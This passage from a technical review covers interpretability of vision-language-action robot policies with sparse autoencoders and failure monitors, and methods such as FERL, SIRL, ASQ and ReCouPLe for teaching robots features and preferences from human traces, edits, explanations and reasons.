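where $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Here $c$ is the share of episodes in which the feature is ever active, and the other three are averages over those episodes: $o$ is how many times it switches on, $a$ its peak strength, and $r$ the share of the episode that each activation lasts.

By this measure, 97.4% of $\pi_{0.5}$'s features and 99.6% of OpenVLA's were memorised after fine-tuning on LIBERO. After fine-tuning on DROID, a larger and more varied collection of recordings, the share for $\pi_{0.5}$ was 89.2%. It makes sense that larger, more varied data would lead to less memorisation, but the DROID classifier used different weights, which could explain part of the gap.

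The formula also gives low scores to features for events that happen once per episode. Suppose a feature switches on once in every episode, for a tenth of the episode, with a peak strength of 0.5. Its score is −4.20 + 1.89 + 1.80 + 0.26 − 0.04 = −0.29, which gives a 0.43 probability of being general, so it counts as memorised although it appears in every episode. If it switched on twice per episode, the probability would be 0.83. One of the features that Swann and colleagues single out as general is active mainly when the robot is about to finish its task. It appeared in over 99% of episodes, but its probability was only 0.58.

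Some of the general features had effects that fit their names when Swann and colleagues added their directions to the activations. They tried each feature on three tasks. One feature was active when the hand was above an object, just before a grasp. Adding it made the robot approach the object and hover over it without picking it up. Another was active while the robot carried an object to its goal. Adding it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the goal, in one case pushing the basket out of the way. Because the goal was in its usual place, this second feature could mean either "towards the basket" or "towards where the basket stands".

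Ahmed and colleagues argue that the high share of memorised features comes from Swann and colleagues' method, which averaged the activations of all the tokens in a frame (the image patches, the words and the robot's own state) before fitting the SAE. Suppose five of 500 tokens carry a signal that the gripper is about to close, while the look of the room affects all 500. Averaging leaves the room signal at full strength but cuts the gripper signal to 1%. An SAE fitted to such averages might well find mostly features that identify rooms. They also object that a person named each feature after looking at the episodes where it was active, and nobody tested the names on other episodes.

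The paper's own method, MIND, fits the SAE to each token separately. It uses a list of concepts fixed in advance, including states such as "bowl grasped" and decisions such as "gripper closing next". For each pair of feature and concept, it computes precision, the share of the feature's activations during which the concept is true, and recall, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active 200 times, 190 of them just before the gripper closes. Its precision for "gripper closing next" is 0.95, and if the data contain 1,000 such moments, its recall is 0.19. MIND names each feature after the concept with the highest recall, provided that both numbers reach a minimum. They must also reach that minimum on episodes that weren't used to choose the name.

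The names of many features still fit when the policy was tested from new starting positions and on a new task. Single neurons and random directions in the same policy yielded no names that still fit. The steering results are also more systematic than those of Swann and colleagues. For 12 of 14 motion concepts in OpenVLA, holding one named feature at a high value raised the share of steps in which the arm moved the named way from 0.00–0.25 to 0.92–1.00. Random features of the same strength had no such effect.

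Other work supports the complaint about averaging. Grant and colleagues ran $\pi_{0.5}$ on SAE reconstructions of its own activations. Reconstructions from averaged tokens reduced success to zero at each of the first 13 layers that process images and text, including the layer that Swann and colleagues mainly studied. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) describes SAEs fitted to about 52 million separate tokens from a VLA called MolmoAct2. In new scenes, editing an average of 3.5 features at the word for the target object redirected most of the robot's predicted reach to another object. Features that each span three dimensions instead of one did slightly better with fewer edits.

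None of this shows that the share of memorised features is low. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a feature's name holds on new episodes, while Swann and colleagues measured how widely each feature is active. An SAE with tens of thousands of features could have several hundred reliable names even if most of its features were tied to one room. MIND ignores features that match nothing on its list, so it provides little information about how many such features there are. Running Swann and colleagues' classifier on MIND's features would be a fairer comparison.

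### Warning of failures

MIND also uses its named features to monitor the robot. It records whether each feature is active now, how active it has been recently and how often it switches on and off. A linear model trained on successful and failed episodes turns these numbers into a score and raises an alarm when the score stays high. On $\pi_{0.5}$, the score ranked a failed episode above a successful one with probability 0.991, compared with 0.988 for a detector that used the full activations. Using only the named features therefore did not worsen detection, and Ahmed and colleagues report that it halved the number of false alarms.

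The more distinctive claim is that the monitor explains the failure. The score is a weighted sum, so each feature's contribution can be calculated exactly. Suppose the gripper closes short of a bowl. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is active and the one for "gripper near bowl" isn't, MIND attributes the failure to the policy's choice to close too early rather than to an error in locating the bowl.

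That account explains why the alarm went off, but not necessarily why the robot failed. The weights reflect which features tend to accompany failed episodes, and a feature can be a symptom of failure rather than a cause. The steering test covers only the decision concepts. For "gripper near bowl", the evidence shows only that the policy represents the concept, so when the feature is inactive, the policy may have lost track of the bowl or may be tracking it in some other way.

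### Features that change at key moments

*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's behaviour to find features, so that nobody has to inspect them one by one. The method reduces the path of the robot's hand to straight lines between as few points as possible, while staying close to the original path. These points tend to fall where something happens, such as a grasp or a release. The researchers group similar points across episodes using the camera images, the robot's state and the time, then look for features whose activity jumps or spikes at those moments.

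They also found that an SAE can reconstruct activations almost perfectly and still ruin the policy. In one middle layer of OpenVLA, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the real activations with it cut success from 68.0% to zero. OpenVLA picks each part of an action from 256 discrete values, so a small error can tip it into the wrong one, and the errors accumulate. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces continuous actions and kept a success rate above 95% in every layer they tried. To avoid the problem when testing a feature, Jin and colleagues leave the original activation $h$ in place and add only the difference that the edit makes:

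$$h' = h + \text{Dec}(z') - \text{Dec}(z),$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the feature strengths before and after the edit, and Dec turns them back into an activation.

In OpenVLA, editing single features that changed at key moments lowered the success rate and had stronger effects than editing the most active features or random ones. The results for $\pi_{0.5}$ were less informative. Its image-and-text layers barely responded to edits of a single feature, while its action expert failed under nearly every score-based method of choosing features, so those failures are weak evidence of what the edited features mean.

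### Has any of this exposed a hidden shortcut?

No study yet seems to have clearly identified a spurious feature in a VLA's activations that behavioural tests had missed, then confirmed it by changing the scene. Grant and colleagues described position-bound movements after benchmarks had already shown that these policies fail when objects are moved. MIND's list of concepts covers the robot's task, so a feature that responds to a shadow or a wall tile would get no name and be left out of the monitor. Jin and colleagues point out that their method can't detect a switch to a different object if the hand's path stays the same, so it would miss an arm stacking the wrong blocks because someone has swapped them.

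SAEs can at least suggest where to look for spurious features. In the policy fine-tuned on DROID, Swann and colleagues describe a feature that is most active when the robot grasps chess pieces in one particular office, and less active for chess boards elsewhere. It could be a shortcut, if the policy grasps chess pieces properly only when it recognises the office. It could also harmlessly reflect where most of the chess recordings were made. A tester could find out by having the robot grasp pieces from the same board in another room, first with the feature unchanged and then with its activity raised to its level in the office. If the robot grasps badly in the new room and the added activity restores the grasp, the policy depends on the office.

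## How can a person teach the robot a concept it lacks?

If a tester finds that a robot relies on the table edge and has no feature for the laptop, someone has to teach it that feature. In *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, Bobu and colleagues argue that the robot should first learn which features people care about, from input that people give for that purpose, and only then learn the task. A robot that has to learn both from the same demonstrations can easily fit those demonstrations using features that nobody cares about.

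The separate step may also save effort, because many tasks share the same features. In *SIRL*, Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a person who usually wants the robot to keep her mug away from her laptop. When the mug holds only an espresso, she wants it close to the laptop to keep the rest of the table clear. A robot that already has the laptop feature only has to learn a new weight for it.

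### What a good set of features requires

Bobu and colleagues list four requirements for a robot's features. The features should capture everything relevant to the task, leave out everything irrelevant, take little effort to teach, and make sense to people.

These requirements conflict. Raw camera images leave out almost nothing, but they include a great deal that doesn't matter, and the robot needs many varied demonstrations to learn what does. A short handwritten list of features is easy to read but will probably miss something. Each feature a person adds takes time to teach, and if it turns out not to matter, the robot may rely on it instead of one that does. A network can also learn a compact representation without labels, for instance by learning to reconstruct images, but the designer then has to find a training task that happens to bring out what people care about. A review of more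 than 100 papers concludes that better-structured representations match people's own more closely but always require more human effort.

The score for a representation subtracts the same penalty for each dimension, so it captures the "nothing irrelevant" requirement only roughly. It penalises a feature for the colour of the wall as much as one for the table edge, although the table edge is much more likely to serve as a proxy for the laptop.

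### Learning a feature from guided movements

Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which Bobu and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a feature when the robot turns out to need one. For the coffee-carrying arm, it works like this:

1. The person pushes the arm, and the robot estimates its confidence that the features it knows can explain the push. If its confidence is above a threshold, it updates its weights as usual.
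2. If its confidence is below the threshold, it asks for feature traces. A feature trace is a short movement from a state where the missing feature is strong to a state where it is weak. The person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and leads it away until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this from several heights and in several directions.
3. A neural network learns a function $\phi(s)$ whose value falls along every trace.
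4. The robot adds $\phi$ to its list of features, with a weight of zero.
5. It returns to the push that it couldn't explain, uses it to update the weights, and plans a new path.

A trace gives the network an ordering of states, so the person never has to put a number on any of them. Bobu and colleagues, in their longer 2022 account, note that people are unreliable at assigning such numbers and that the network would need a very large set of them. Each pair of states is treated as a comparison, and the Bradley-Terry formula, with the feature in place of the reward, gives the probability $P(s \succ s')$ that state $s$ has the higher feature value.

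Training minimises

$$L = -\sum_{\text{ordered}} \log P(s \succ s') \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\text{matched}} \big[\log P(s \succ s') + \log P(s' \succ s)\big].$$

Each ordered pair comes from a single trace, and the earlier state $s$ should have the higher value. Suppose the network outputs 0.9 for a state above the laptop and 0.1 for one at the end of the trace. Then $P$ is 0.69, and the pair adds 0.37 to the loss. If the two values were swapped, the pair would add 1.17.

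Each matched pair contains either the starts or the ends of two different traces. The loss on these pairs is smallest when the two values are equal, so it pushes all the traces to run from the same high value to the same low one. Without it, the network could give the start of one trace a lower value than the end of another and still order the values within each trace correctly.

A few traces yield a lot of data. A trace of 31 states contains 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces provide 4,650, but only 90 matched pairs. To compensate, Bobu and colleagues repeated each matched pair five times and multiplied its loss by ten.

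In the coffee example, the robot started with a weight of 0 on table distance and 1 on efficiency, and the person's push made it carry the cup high over the laptop. Suppose it now has a third feature, horizontal closeness to the laptop, and the push lowered this by 0.6. FERL updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most, so with a step size of 1, closeness gets a weight of −0.6 and the other two weights stay the same. If closeness is 0.9 for both paths that cross the laptop and 0 for the path around it, the low direct path scores 0.46, the high path 0.31 and the path around the laptop 0.85. The robot therefore takes the path around the laptop, which previously ranked last.

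As before, the robot won't notice the gap if the person lifts the arm straight up, and then it never asks for a trace.

### How many traces a feature needs

The researchers taught a physical arm six features:

| Feature | What it measures | How the person traces it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height of the hand above the table | From high up, down to the table |
| Coffee | Tilt of the cup | From upside down to upright |
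| Laptop | Horizontal closeness to the laptop, within 30 cm | From above the laptop outwards |
| Test laptop location | The same, with the laptop in a new place for the test | The same, with the laptop in various places |
| Proxemics | Closeness to a person, with more weight in front of her than at her side | From in front of her outwards, going further in front than to the side |
| Between objects | Being above either of two objects or, to a lesser extent, between them | Several kinds of trace, some with stated start or end values |

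They compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 random positions within the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. The error generally fell with more traces. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The between-objects feature needed more, and even with ten traces the network learned only its general shape.

The figure of four traces for the laptop comes from a test in which the laptop was in the same place as in training, so a network that had learned to avoid that part of the table would have done just as well. Only the test-laptop-location feature rules this out. For that feature, the researchers collected 40 traces with the laptop in various positions, twice as many as for the ordinary laptop feature.

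### Traces compared with demonstrations

The researchers compared FERL on three tasks with deep inverse reinforcement learning, which trains a network to produce a reward that makes a person's demonstrations likely. In each task the robot lacked one feature, either the laptop, the table or proxemics, and had two others, one of which was irrelevant. The network for deep inverse reinforcement learning received the known features as well as the raw coordinates.

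FERL learned a reward closer to the true one than deep inverse reinforcement learning did at every amount of data (p < 0.0001). It did so even though Bobu and colleagues gave it less data, since its traces averaged 31 states and the demonstrations for the other method averaged 61. FERL also improved steadily with more traces, but deep inverse reinforcement learning did not with more demonstrations. In a later summary, Bobu and colleagues reported that the error with separately taught features was about a third of the error with raw input.

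This makes sense because someone who demonstrates carrying coffee around a laptop never takes the cup over it. The network has to extrapolate the reward above the laptop, where it matters most, while a trace starts there. A trace also orders individual states, whereas a demonstration is evidence only about the total reward of a whole path. But FERL receives more information, because the person has already decided which feature to teach, while deep inverse reinforcement learning has to infer it from the demonstrations. The experiment therefore measures how much this extra information helps, not whether FERL is better at identifying which features matter.

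FERL's advantage was less consistent when the robot had to learn every feature from scratch. With one simple feature, both methods produced equally good paths. Across all three tasks, which had one, two and three features, the methods did not differ significantly in path quality. FERL did better when the researchers left out the one-feature task (p = 0.0097), but they chose that analysis after seeing the first result.

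### Can ordinary users teach features?

The user study had twelve participants, all with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of guiding a real one. After practising on one feature, each gave ten traces for the table, the laptop and proxemics. The learned features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than those that experts had taught in the same simulator (p = 0.096). With so few participants, this doesn't establish that the two were equally good, and the researchers expected some loss of quality.

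When the robot was missing just one feature, the features these participants taught still led to better rewards than deep inverse reinforcement learning, which used experts' demonstrations on the physical arm. When the robot combined several of them into a reward from scratch, the advantage disappeared. Errors in the separate features probably added up, but the mouse interface may also have contributed. Several participants complained that they knew which traces they wanted to give but couldn't produce them with it.

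The researchers also told participants which feature to teach. In a kitchen, the person would have to work out that she pushed the robot because of the laptop, and then think of movements that isolate that feature. This is fairly easy for distance to an object, but much harder for something like comfort.

### Inputs that move together

A feature trace can contain a spurious correlation. As the robot's hand moves away from the laptop, its elbow and wrist move too, and the network can learn to use their positions instead of the hand's. FERL's full description of a scene has 97 numbers: seven joint angles, the coordinates of the joints and objects, and the orientation of every joint. Many of these numbers are redundant, and Bobu and colleagues found that networks trained on all 97 often picked up spurious correlations.

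The researchers cut the input to 36 numbers, 27 coordinates and nine for the orientation of the hand, though their main results use only the coordinates or only the orientation. When they trained on all 36, four of the six features were still fine, but proxemics and the laptop in a new location became significantly worse. The network had trouble learning the between-objects feature even from the 27 coordinates alone. It learned that feature's finer structure only when the researchers reduced the input to nine numbers for the positions of the hand and the two objects.

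They also tried to choose the inputs automatically. Their algorithm trains one network on positions and another on orientations, using half of the traces, and keeps the one that does better on the other half. It chose correctly in about 85% of experiments, but it made the results more variable because a wrong choice left the network without the inputs it needed. This check also can't detect a laptop that never moved, since both halves of the traces come from the same scene.

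So teaching features separately reduces the problem of spurious features but doesn't remove it. The network has to learn one property instead of a whole reward, and the person can choose traces that vary everything else except the laptop's position, which she can't change by moving the arm.

### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

Ngui and colleagues' method, FERRET (Feature Learning from Environmental and Robot-Relational Edit Traces), lets her do that. The robot replays the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until she finds the motion acceptable. She does this in extended reality, with a virtual robot and virtual objects, so she can put the arm in a bad position without breaking anything. She can also change an object's properties, for instance by swapping an empty cup for a full one.

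Unlike pushing the robot's arm, sliding the laptop out from under it doesn't change the arm's height, posture, path length or distance from the table edge. Only the laptop's position changes, so that must be why the scene has improved.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows how much this helps. A laptop feature might be 1 above the laptop and 0 far from it, and a place feature 1 above the laptop's original spot and 0 far from that spot. If the arm moves away and the laptop stays put, both features fall from 1 to 0 and give the observed ordering a probability of 0.73, so the trace favours neither. If the laptop moves away and the arm stays put, the laptop feature still falls from 1 to 0, but the place feature stays at 1 and gives the ordering a probability of only 0.5. Comparing just the start and end of this edit favours the laptop feature by 0.73 to 0.5, or about 1.5 to 1. Ten independent edits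 would favour it by about 45 to 1.

The researchers tested this in the scene with a cup beside the laptop, where none of their four models had learned the right feature from movements of the arm. When they trained the models on edits that moved the laptop away, one of the four learned a feature close to the true one.

The successful model, called the relational model, describes each object by its type, its attributes and the position of the robot's hand relative to it. Sliding the laptop 20 cm to the left therefore has the same effect on the laptop's part of the input as moving the hand 20 cm to the right. A shared network scores each object separately. The model then combines the scores with a soft version of the maximum,

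$$\tau \log \sum_o e^{g_o/\tau},$$

where $g_o$ is the score of object $o$ and $\tau$ is 0.5. If the laptop scores 2 and the cup −1, the result is 2.00, so a cup that doesn't matter has almost no effect on the total. A final step rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

The other models did worse with the same edits. FERL's original network couldn't associate the feature with the laptop. Two graph networks, which pass information between objects before scoring the scene, marked much too wide an area as costly. The edits made it possible to identify the laptop, but the robot also needed a model with a suitable structure to use them. That structure requires people to supply each object's type and attributes by hand.

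The graph networks did better when the robot had to avoid the laptop while carrying an open cup but not a closed one. For this test, the researchers went back to moving the arm and added closed-cup traces along which the feature should stay constant. With the closed cup, the graph networks had almost no error. FERL's network has no input for whether a cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both cups.

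The researchers also generated the edits themselves and ran no user study, so we don't yet know whether people would move one object at a time, or how they would choose between moving an object and moving the arm. People would need to do both, because they can't express a preference about the arm's speed or posture by rearranging the table.

### Learning from similarity judgements and labels

Traces and edits both require the person to know which feature she wants to teach. Bobu and colleagues designed SIRL for people who can't break down what they care about into features. The robot shows the person three movements, and she picks the two that are most alike. If she cares about the laptop and the height of the cup, she might pair two movements that look different but both stay low and clear of the laptop.

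A network turns each movement $\xi$ into a short list of numbers, $\phi(\xi)$. Let $d$ be the squared distance between two such lists. For a pair of similar movements $A$ and $P$, and the odd one out, $N$, the loss is

$$\max\big(d(A,P) - d(A,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big).$$

The algorithm also computes this loss with $A$ and $P$ swapped and adds the two results. The loss is zero once the odd one out is further away than the similar movement by at least the margin $\alpha$. With a margin of 1, distances of 0.5 to the similar movement and 1.2 to the odd one out give a loss of 0.3, so training would widen the gap between the two distances. The robot then learns each person's reward from ordinary preference comparisons, using the short list as its input.

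If two movements differ only in their distance from the table edge and the person calls them alike, training makes their representations more similar, and the robot's representation tends to lose that distance. This works only if the robot shows her movements in which distance from the laptop and distance from the edge don't always change together. If they vary together in every set of three movements, her answers can't show which one matters to her, just as preference comparisons couldn't.

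The researchers tested SIRL in a small grid world and on a simulated arm. Each of the arm's movements consisted of 2,037 numbers, but the simulated person cared about only four features. Rewards learned from SIRL's representations carried over to new situations better than rewards learned from networks trained without human input or on preferences for other tasks. In a study with real people, the improvement was statistically significant but much smaller. The researchers attributed this partly to an interface that made the movements hard to judge. Some participants also had trouble weighing one feature against another, which suggests that their answers depended on their preferences and on which features they noticed.

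A person can also label examples of a concept directly, but networks working from camera or depth data need a lot of labels. *Learning Perceptual Concepts by Bootstrapping from Human Queries*, which Bobu summarises on her website, divides the work into two stages. First, people give a small number of labels, from which the robot learns a simplified form of the concept based on the objects' geometry. This small model then labels a much larger set of simulated 3D scans, which are used to train a bigger network. People have to label less, but the bigger network learns the small model's mistakes. If the small model had learned "near the edge" instead of "near the laptop", it would put that mistake into thousands of labels.

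### Repairing a faulty feature

When a robot can't explain a correction, it may already have the right feature in a form that doesn't work in the new scene. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that FERL would treat this case as a missing feature and learn another one. Over time the robot could collect several overlapping laptop features, each tied to a different part of the table, and a longer list of features allows more spurious correlations.

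In their example, a laptop had a vase on top of it while the robot was learning to avoid the laptop. Later, someone moves the laptop but not the vase. The robot's feature could depend on the position of either object, and the original traces fit both equally well. If the person pushes the arm away as it nears the laptop in its new position, her correction is evidence that the feature should depend on the laptop's position.

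When its confidence is low, the robot therefore first uses corrections near an object to diagnose whether any of its existing features relates to that object. If none does, it asks the person to teach a new feature, as in FERL. If one does, it expands that feature's training data to cover the new arrangement. For the laptop, it could shift the recorded hand positions and the laptop by the same amount and also train on the shifted copies, which would give the network varied scenes without requiring more traces from the person. If the diagnosis were wrong, the extra data would reinforce the robot's tendency to avoid the vase. Lourenço and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated arm, so its reliability with a real robot and ordinary users is unknown.

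Someone should check a new or repaired feature before the robot relies on it. Bobu and colleagues suggest two ways. The robot could estimate its confidence again to see whether the feature explains the person's original push. It could also display the feature as a map, or show the behaviour it leads to, and let the person decide. A feature that tracks the laptop's old position instead of the laptop would pass the confidence check, because it explains that push equally well. The map would reveal the mistake if someone moved the laptop before looking at it.

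## How can a person tell the robot which feature matters?

A robot that has a feature for the laptop still has to learn how much weight to give that feature. The person's demonstrations may not show the right weight, either because the distance to the laptop varies together with something else or because she paid it too little attention while teaching. The robot can ask her how much the feature matters, she can explain what she is doing as she teaches, or a language model can provide a guess based on what people usually care about.

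### Indifference and neglect look alike

Imagine that a person guides the robot's arm across a cluttered table several times. She wants the coffee kept away from the laptop, but it is hard to attend to everything at once. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, so her paths pass the laptop at varying distances. Merker and colleagues point out that these demonstrations don't show whether she is indifferent to the laptop or merely neglected it. Standard methods assume indifference, so the robot later keeps the cup upright but carries it too close to the laptop.

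Their model of the person is a Boltzmann model in which every feature has its own reliability:

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about feature $i$, and $\beta_i$ is how consistently her demonstrations reflect it. Only their product affects what she does. The product is zero both when she cares a lot but pays no attention ($\theta_i = 2$, $\beta_i = 0$) and when she doesn't care at all ($\theta_i = 0$). In both cases, the feature makes no path more likely than another, so more demonstrations of the same kind can't distinguish the two cases.

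Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ) looks for features whose values vary widely between demonstrations. Suppose five paths pass the laptop at 10, 35, 20, 50 and 15 cm. The variance is about 268 cm², but whether that is large depends on the feature and the scene. ASQ therefore simulates policies that optimise each feature and policies that ignore it, and records how much the feature varies in each case. If a variance of 268 is six times as likely under policies that ignore the laptop as under policies that optimise distance from it, and both explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the demonstrations ignored the laptop is 6/7, or about 0.86.

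ASQ makes this calculation for every possible set of neglected features and picks the most probable set. Four features give 16 sets and eight give 256, so a language model first removes the features that a typical person wouldn't care about. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that take that distance into account. If the person cares about the distance, she should now handle it consistently; otherwise it should keep varying and its weight should stay low. When ASQ learns from the old and new demonstrations together, it assigns the named feature a high $\beta$ in the new ones and a low $\beta$ in the old ones, and does the reverse for the other features.

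This procedure can easily miss spurious features, although it does find neglected ones. If a laptop always stands near the table edge and the person keeps a steady distance from it, her distance from the edge will be steady too, and ASQ will treat both features as well specified. Her distance from the laptop may also vary little only because she took the same route every time. Merker and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation treats the variances of different features as independent, although features are often correlated.

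They first tested ASQ on a simulated arm carrying coffee. A simulated person gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of four features, then up to five more in response to questions. When one feature was neglected, ASQ learned better rewards than a robot that asked about random features, and it came close to one that was told which feature to ask about. The gain was smaller in some conditions, such as when the person neglected the table, because paths that satisfied the other three preferences often stayed close to it anyway. The advantage persisted when the researchers added four irrelevant objects and used GPT-5.2 to filter them out. However, the simulated people followed the same model of attention that ASQ assumes, which real people may not.

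### What the question changes for real people

Merker and colleagues then had twelve people guide a physical robot arm. Everyone knew the four objectives: keep the mug upright, near the table, and away from the laptop and people. Before giving new demonstrations, participants either got no guidance, watched the robot carry out what it had learned, or were told which feature it was uncertain about. The researchers added the new demonstrations to a fixed initial set and measured how much the quality of the learned reward changed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

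The reward improved by 0.021 on average after an explanation. It got worse by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after participants had watched the robot. The differences between the explanation and the other two conditions were statistically significant (p < 0.001), though small in absolute terms.

Watching the robot seems to have misled some people about what was wrong. Participants reported emphasising the neglected feature in 15 of 24 tasks after watching the robot, compared with 23 of 24 after an explanation. Without guidance, they reported emphasising it in 20 of 24, but always along with other features.

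The explanation produced the improvement only when the algorithm's weighting took into account what participants had been asked to attend to. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations equally, those that followed an explanation made the reward worse by 0.017. Participants had relaxed their control of the features that the robot didn't mention, so the algorithm could wrongly infer that they didn't care about those features. When the researchers applied the attention-based weighting in all three conditions, the differences between conditions were no longer significant. But in practice a designer has little reason to use that weighting unless the robot has told people what to attend to.

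Explanations didn't significantly reduce reported workload. Five participants preferred the explanation, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show how well ASQ detects neglect in real demonstrations.

### Showing scenes in which the robot would have succeeded

Instead of naming a feature, a system can show the person what would have changed the robot's behaviour. Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, describe a robot that trained on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for her glass one. From the crash alone, she can't easily tell whether the glass, the coffee table or the mug's position was to blame. Their method works like this:

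1. The person marks the attempt as a failure and demonstrates the right behaviour once.
2. The system edits the starting scene, for instance by making the mug ceramic or removing an object, and runs the unchanged policy in each edited scene.
3. It looks for the smallest number of edits after which the policy's actions match her demonstration to within a tolerance at every step.
4. It shows her the failure and the success, names the edited concept and asks whether that concept should matter for the task.
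5. If she answers no, the system copies her demonstration with every available value of the concept and trains the policy on the copies.

The search is a counterfactual test that the system runs automatically. It provides evidence of what the policy depends on, and the person decides whether the policy should depend on it. Her answer is needed because two people may want the robot to learn opposite lessons from the same edit. One owner may want the robot to fetch any mug, while another may consider the glass object a cup and want the robot to leave it.

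Suppose the laptop has moved to the middle of the table and the coffee-carrying arm passes over it. If the policy detours when the system draws a table edge beside the laptop, the policy depends on the edge. Once the person says that the edge is irrelevant, the system can train the policy on copies of her recorded detour with the edge in many places. It couldn't do the same by moving the laptop, because the copies reuse her actions, and a detour around the laptop's old position would be wrong for its new one. The method can therefore make a policy ignore a spurious feature, but the person may still have to demonstrate how the relevant feature should change the path.

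The researchers tested the method on simulated navigation, a task with a key and a locked door, and VIMA, a benchmark for object manipulation. They report that the altered scenes helped people identify irrelevant concepts significantly more accurately, and that the policies then needed fewer demonstrations. The reduction could be large when a concept has many values. VIMA has 81 colours and 29 shapes, so if colour is irrelevant, one demonstration can yield a version in every colour. Andi Peng explains the motivation in *A faster way to teach a robot* (Zewe, 2023): "I don't want to have to demonstrate with 30,000 mugs."

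The person's effort is low because the system tries every edit itself. For one VIMA object, there are 108 ways to change either the colour or the shape (80 + 28), but 2,240 ways to change both. The system also needs a list of the concepts that can vary and a way to edit each one realistically. Like any counterfactual test, the method can't find a cause that isn't on its list. When Zewe's article was published, the researchers hadn't tried the method on real robots.

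### Turning a reason into a direction

A person can also give her reason when she states a preference. In the earlier example from Hwang and colleagues, she could say she prefers the large red box "because the box is larger". Their method, ReCouPLe, uses that reason to constrain which part of the learned reward may explain her choice.

A network turns each attempt $\tau$ into a list of numbers, $\phi(\tau)$. A language model that stays fixed during training turns the task description into a list $\theta$ and the reason into a list $\psi$, both of the same length. The reward is $\phi(\tau)\cdot\theta$. ReCouPLe splits $\phi$ into a part along the reason and a part at right angles to it:

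$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}.$$

Each part contributes to the reward, $r_\parallel = \phi_\parallel\cdot\theta$ and $r_\perp = \phi_\perp\cdot\theta$. Training applies the Bradley-Terry formula to $r_\parallel$ alone, so the reason-aligned part has to explain the preference. In the stricter version of the method, training also minimises the squared difference between the two attempts' values of $r_\perp$. A further term limits the share of the reward that comes from $r_\parallel$, so that the reward can also reflect other information about the task.

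Suppose a network represents each box with two numbers, currently size and redness. Let $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (0.6, 0.8)$. The large red box is $(1, 1)$ and scores 1.4, while the small blue box is $(0, 0)$ and scores 0. This ranking is right, but only 0.6 of the difference comes from size. With the colours swapped, the large blue box scores 0.6 and the small red one scores 0.8, so the ranking is wrong. The penalty on the difference in $r_\perp$ is $0.8^2 = 0.64$. Since $\theta$ is fixed, the network can remove this penalty only by giving both boxes the same second number. If that number is 0, the large blue box still scores 0.6, but the small red one now scores 0.

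This example assumes that the network already uses the first number for size, but nothing in the formula guarantees it. The sentence "the cube is larger" doesn't specify what a larger cube looks like, so if the large box is always red, the network could encode redness along the direction of the reason and still satisfy every part of the training objective.

Hwang and colleagues address this by using the same reason in tasks where colour and size are correlated in opposite ways. The larger cube was red in their picking and pulling tasks and blue in their placing and pushing tasks, so a network that encoded redness as "larger" would be wrong in half the tasks. It could still learn a different colour rule for each task, but a shared direction for size makes that harder. The accuracies below are averages over three training runs of the stricter version with camera images, before and after the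 researchers swapped the colours.

| Task | One task, no reasons | Four tasks, no reasons | Four tasks with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 83.3% → 16.7% | 86.7% → 53.3% | 98.0% → 96.0% |
| Push | 100% → 61.0% | 100% → 86.7% | 100% → 100% |
| Place | 98.0% → 46.0% | 98.7% → 83.3% | 99.3% → 100% |
| Pull | 100% → 5.3% | 100% → 58.7% | 100% → 98.0% |

Training on all four tasks accounts for a large part of the improvement. On the pulling task, it raised accuracy after the swap from 5.3% to 58.7% without reasons, and adding reasons raised accuracy to 98.0%. Reasons helped less when the input was a list of state values. Accuracy after the swap rose from 70.7% to 77.3% on the picking task but fell from 90.7% to 86.0% on the pulling task.

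People may not have to explain every answer. In a two-task experiment with state values, the method reached 82.0% accuracy on the picking task after the swap when every comparison came with a reason, and 78.3% when only a quarter did. Varying the wording of the reasons did no harm either, as accuracy rose to 86.7% with 16 paraphrases per task.

The strict version can go wrong when several things legitimately affect a preference. If one attempt is both faster and safer and the person mentions only safety, the penalty works against including speed in the reward. The researchers so also tried a looser version, which only requires the reason-aligned difference to outweigh the rest. They tested both versions on two tasks in a second simulator, with varied reasons. The background colour correlated with the preferred attempts in opposite ways in the two tasks. After they swapped the backgrounds,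 the looser version scored 79.3% and 90.0%, compared with 71.3% and 76.0% for the strict one and 23.3% and 11.3% for ordinary preference learning on each task alone.

A program with access to the true reward generated all the reasons in these experiments. A person may give a vague or incomplete reason, or she may not know what influenced her. Hwang and colleagues list noisy reasons and the lack of tests on real robots among the limitations of their work.

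### Asking about each feature

In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a person chooses between two examples. She also says which value she prefers for each feature and describes which features mattered to her choice. The algorithm learns from both her overall choice and her answers about individual features, which were weighted equally in the experiments.

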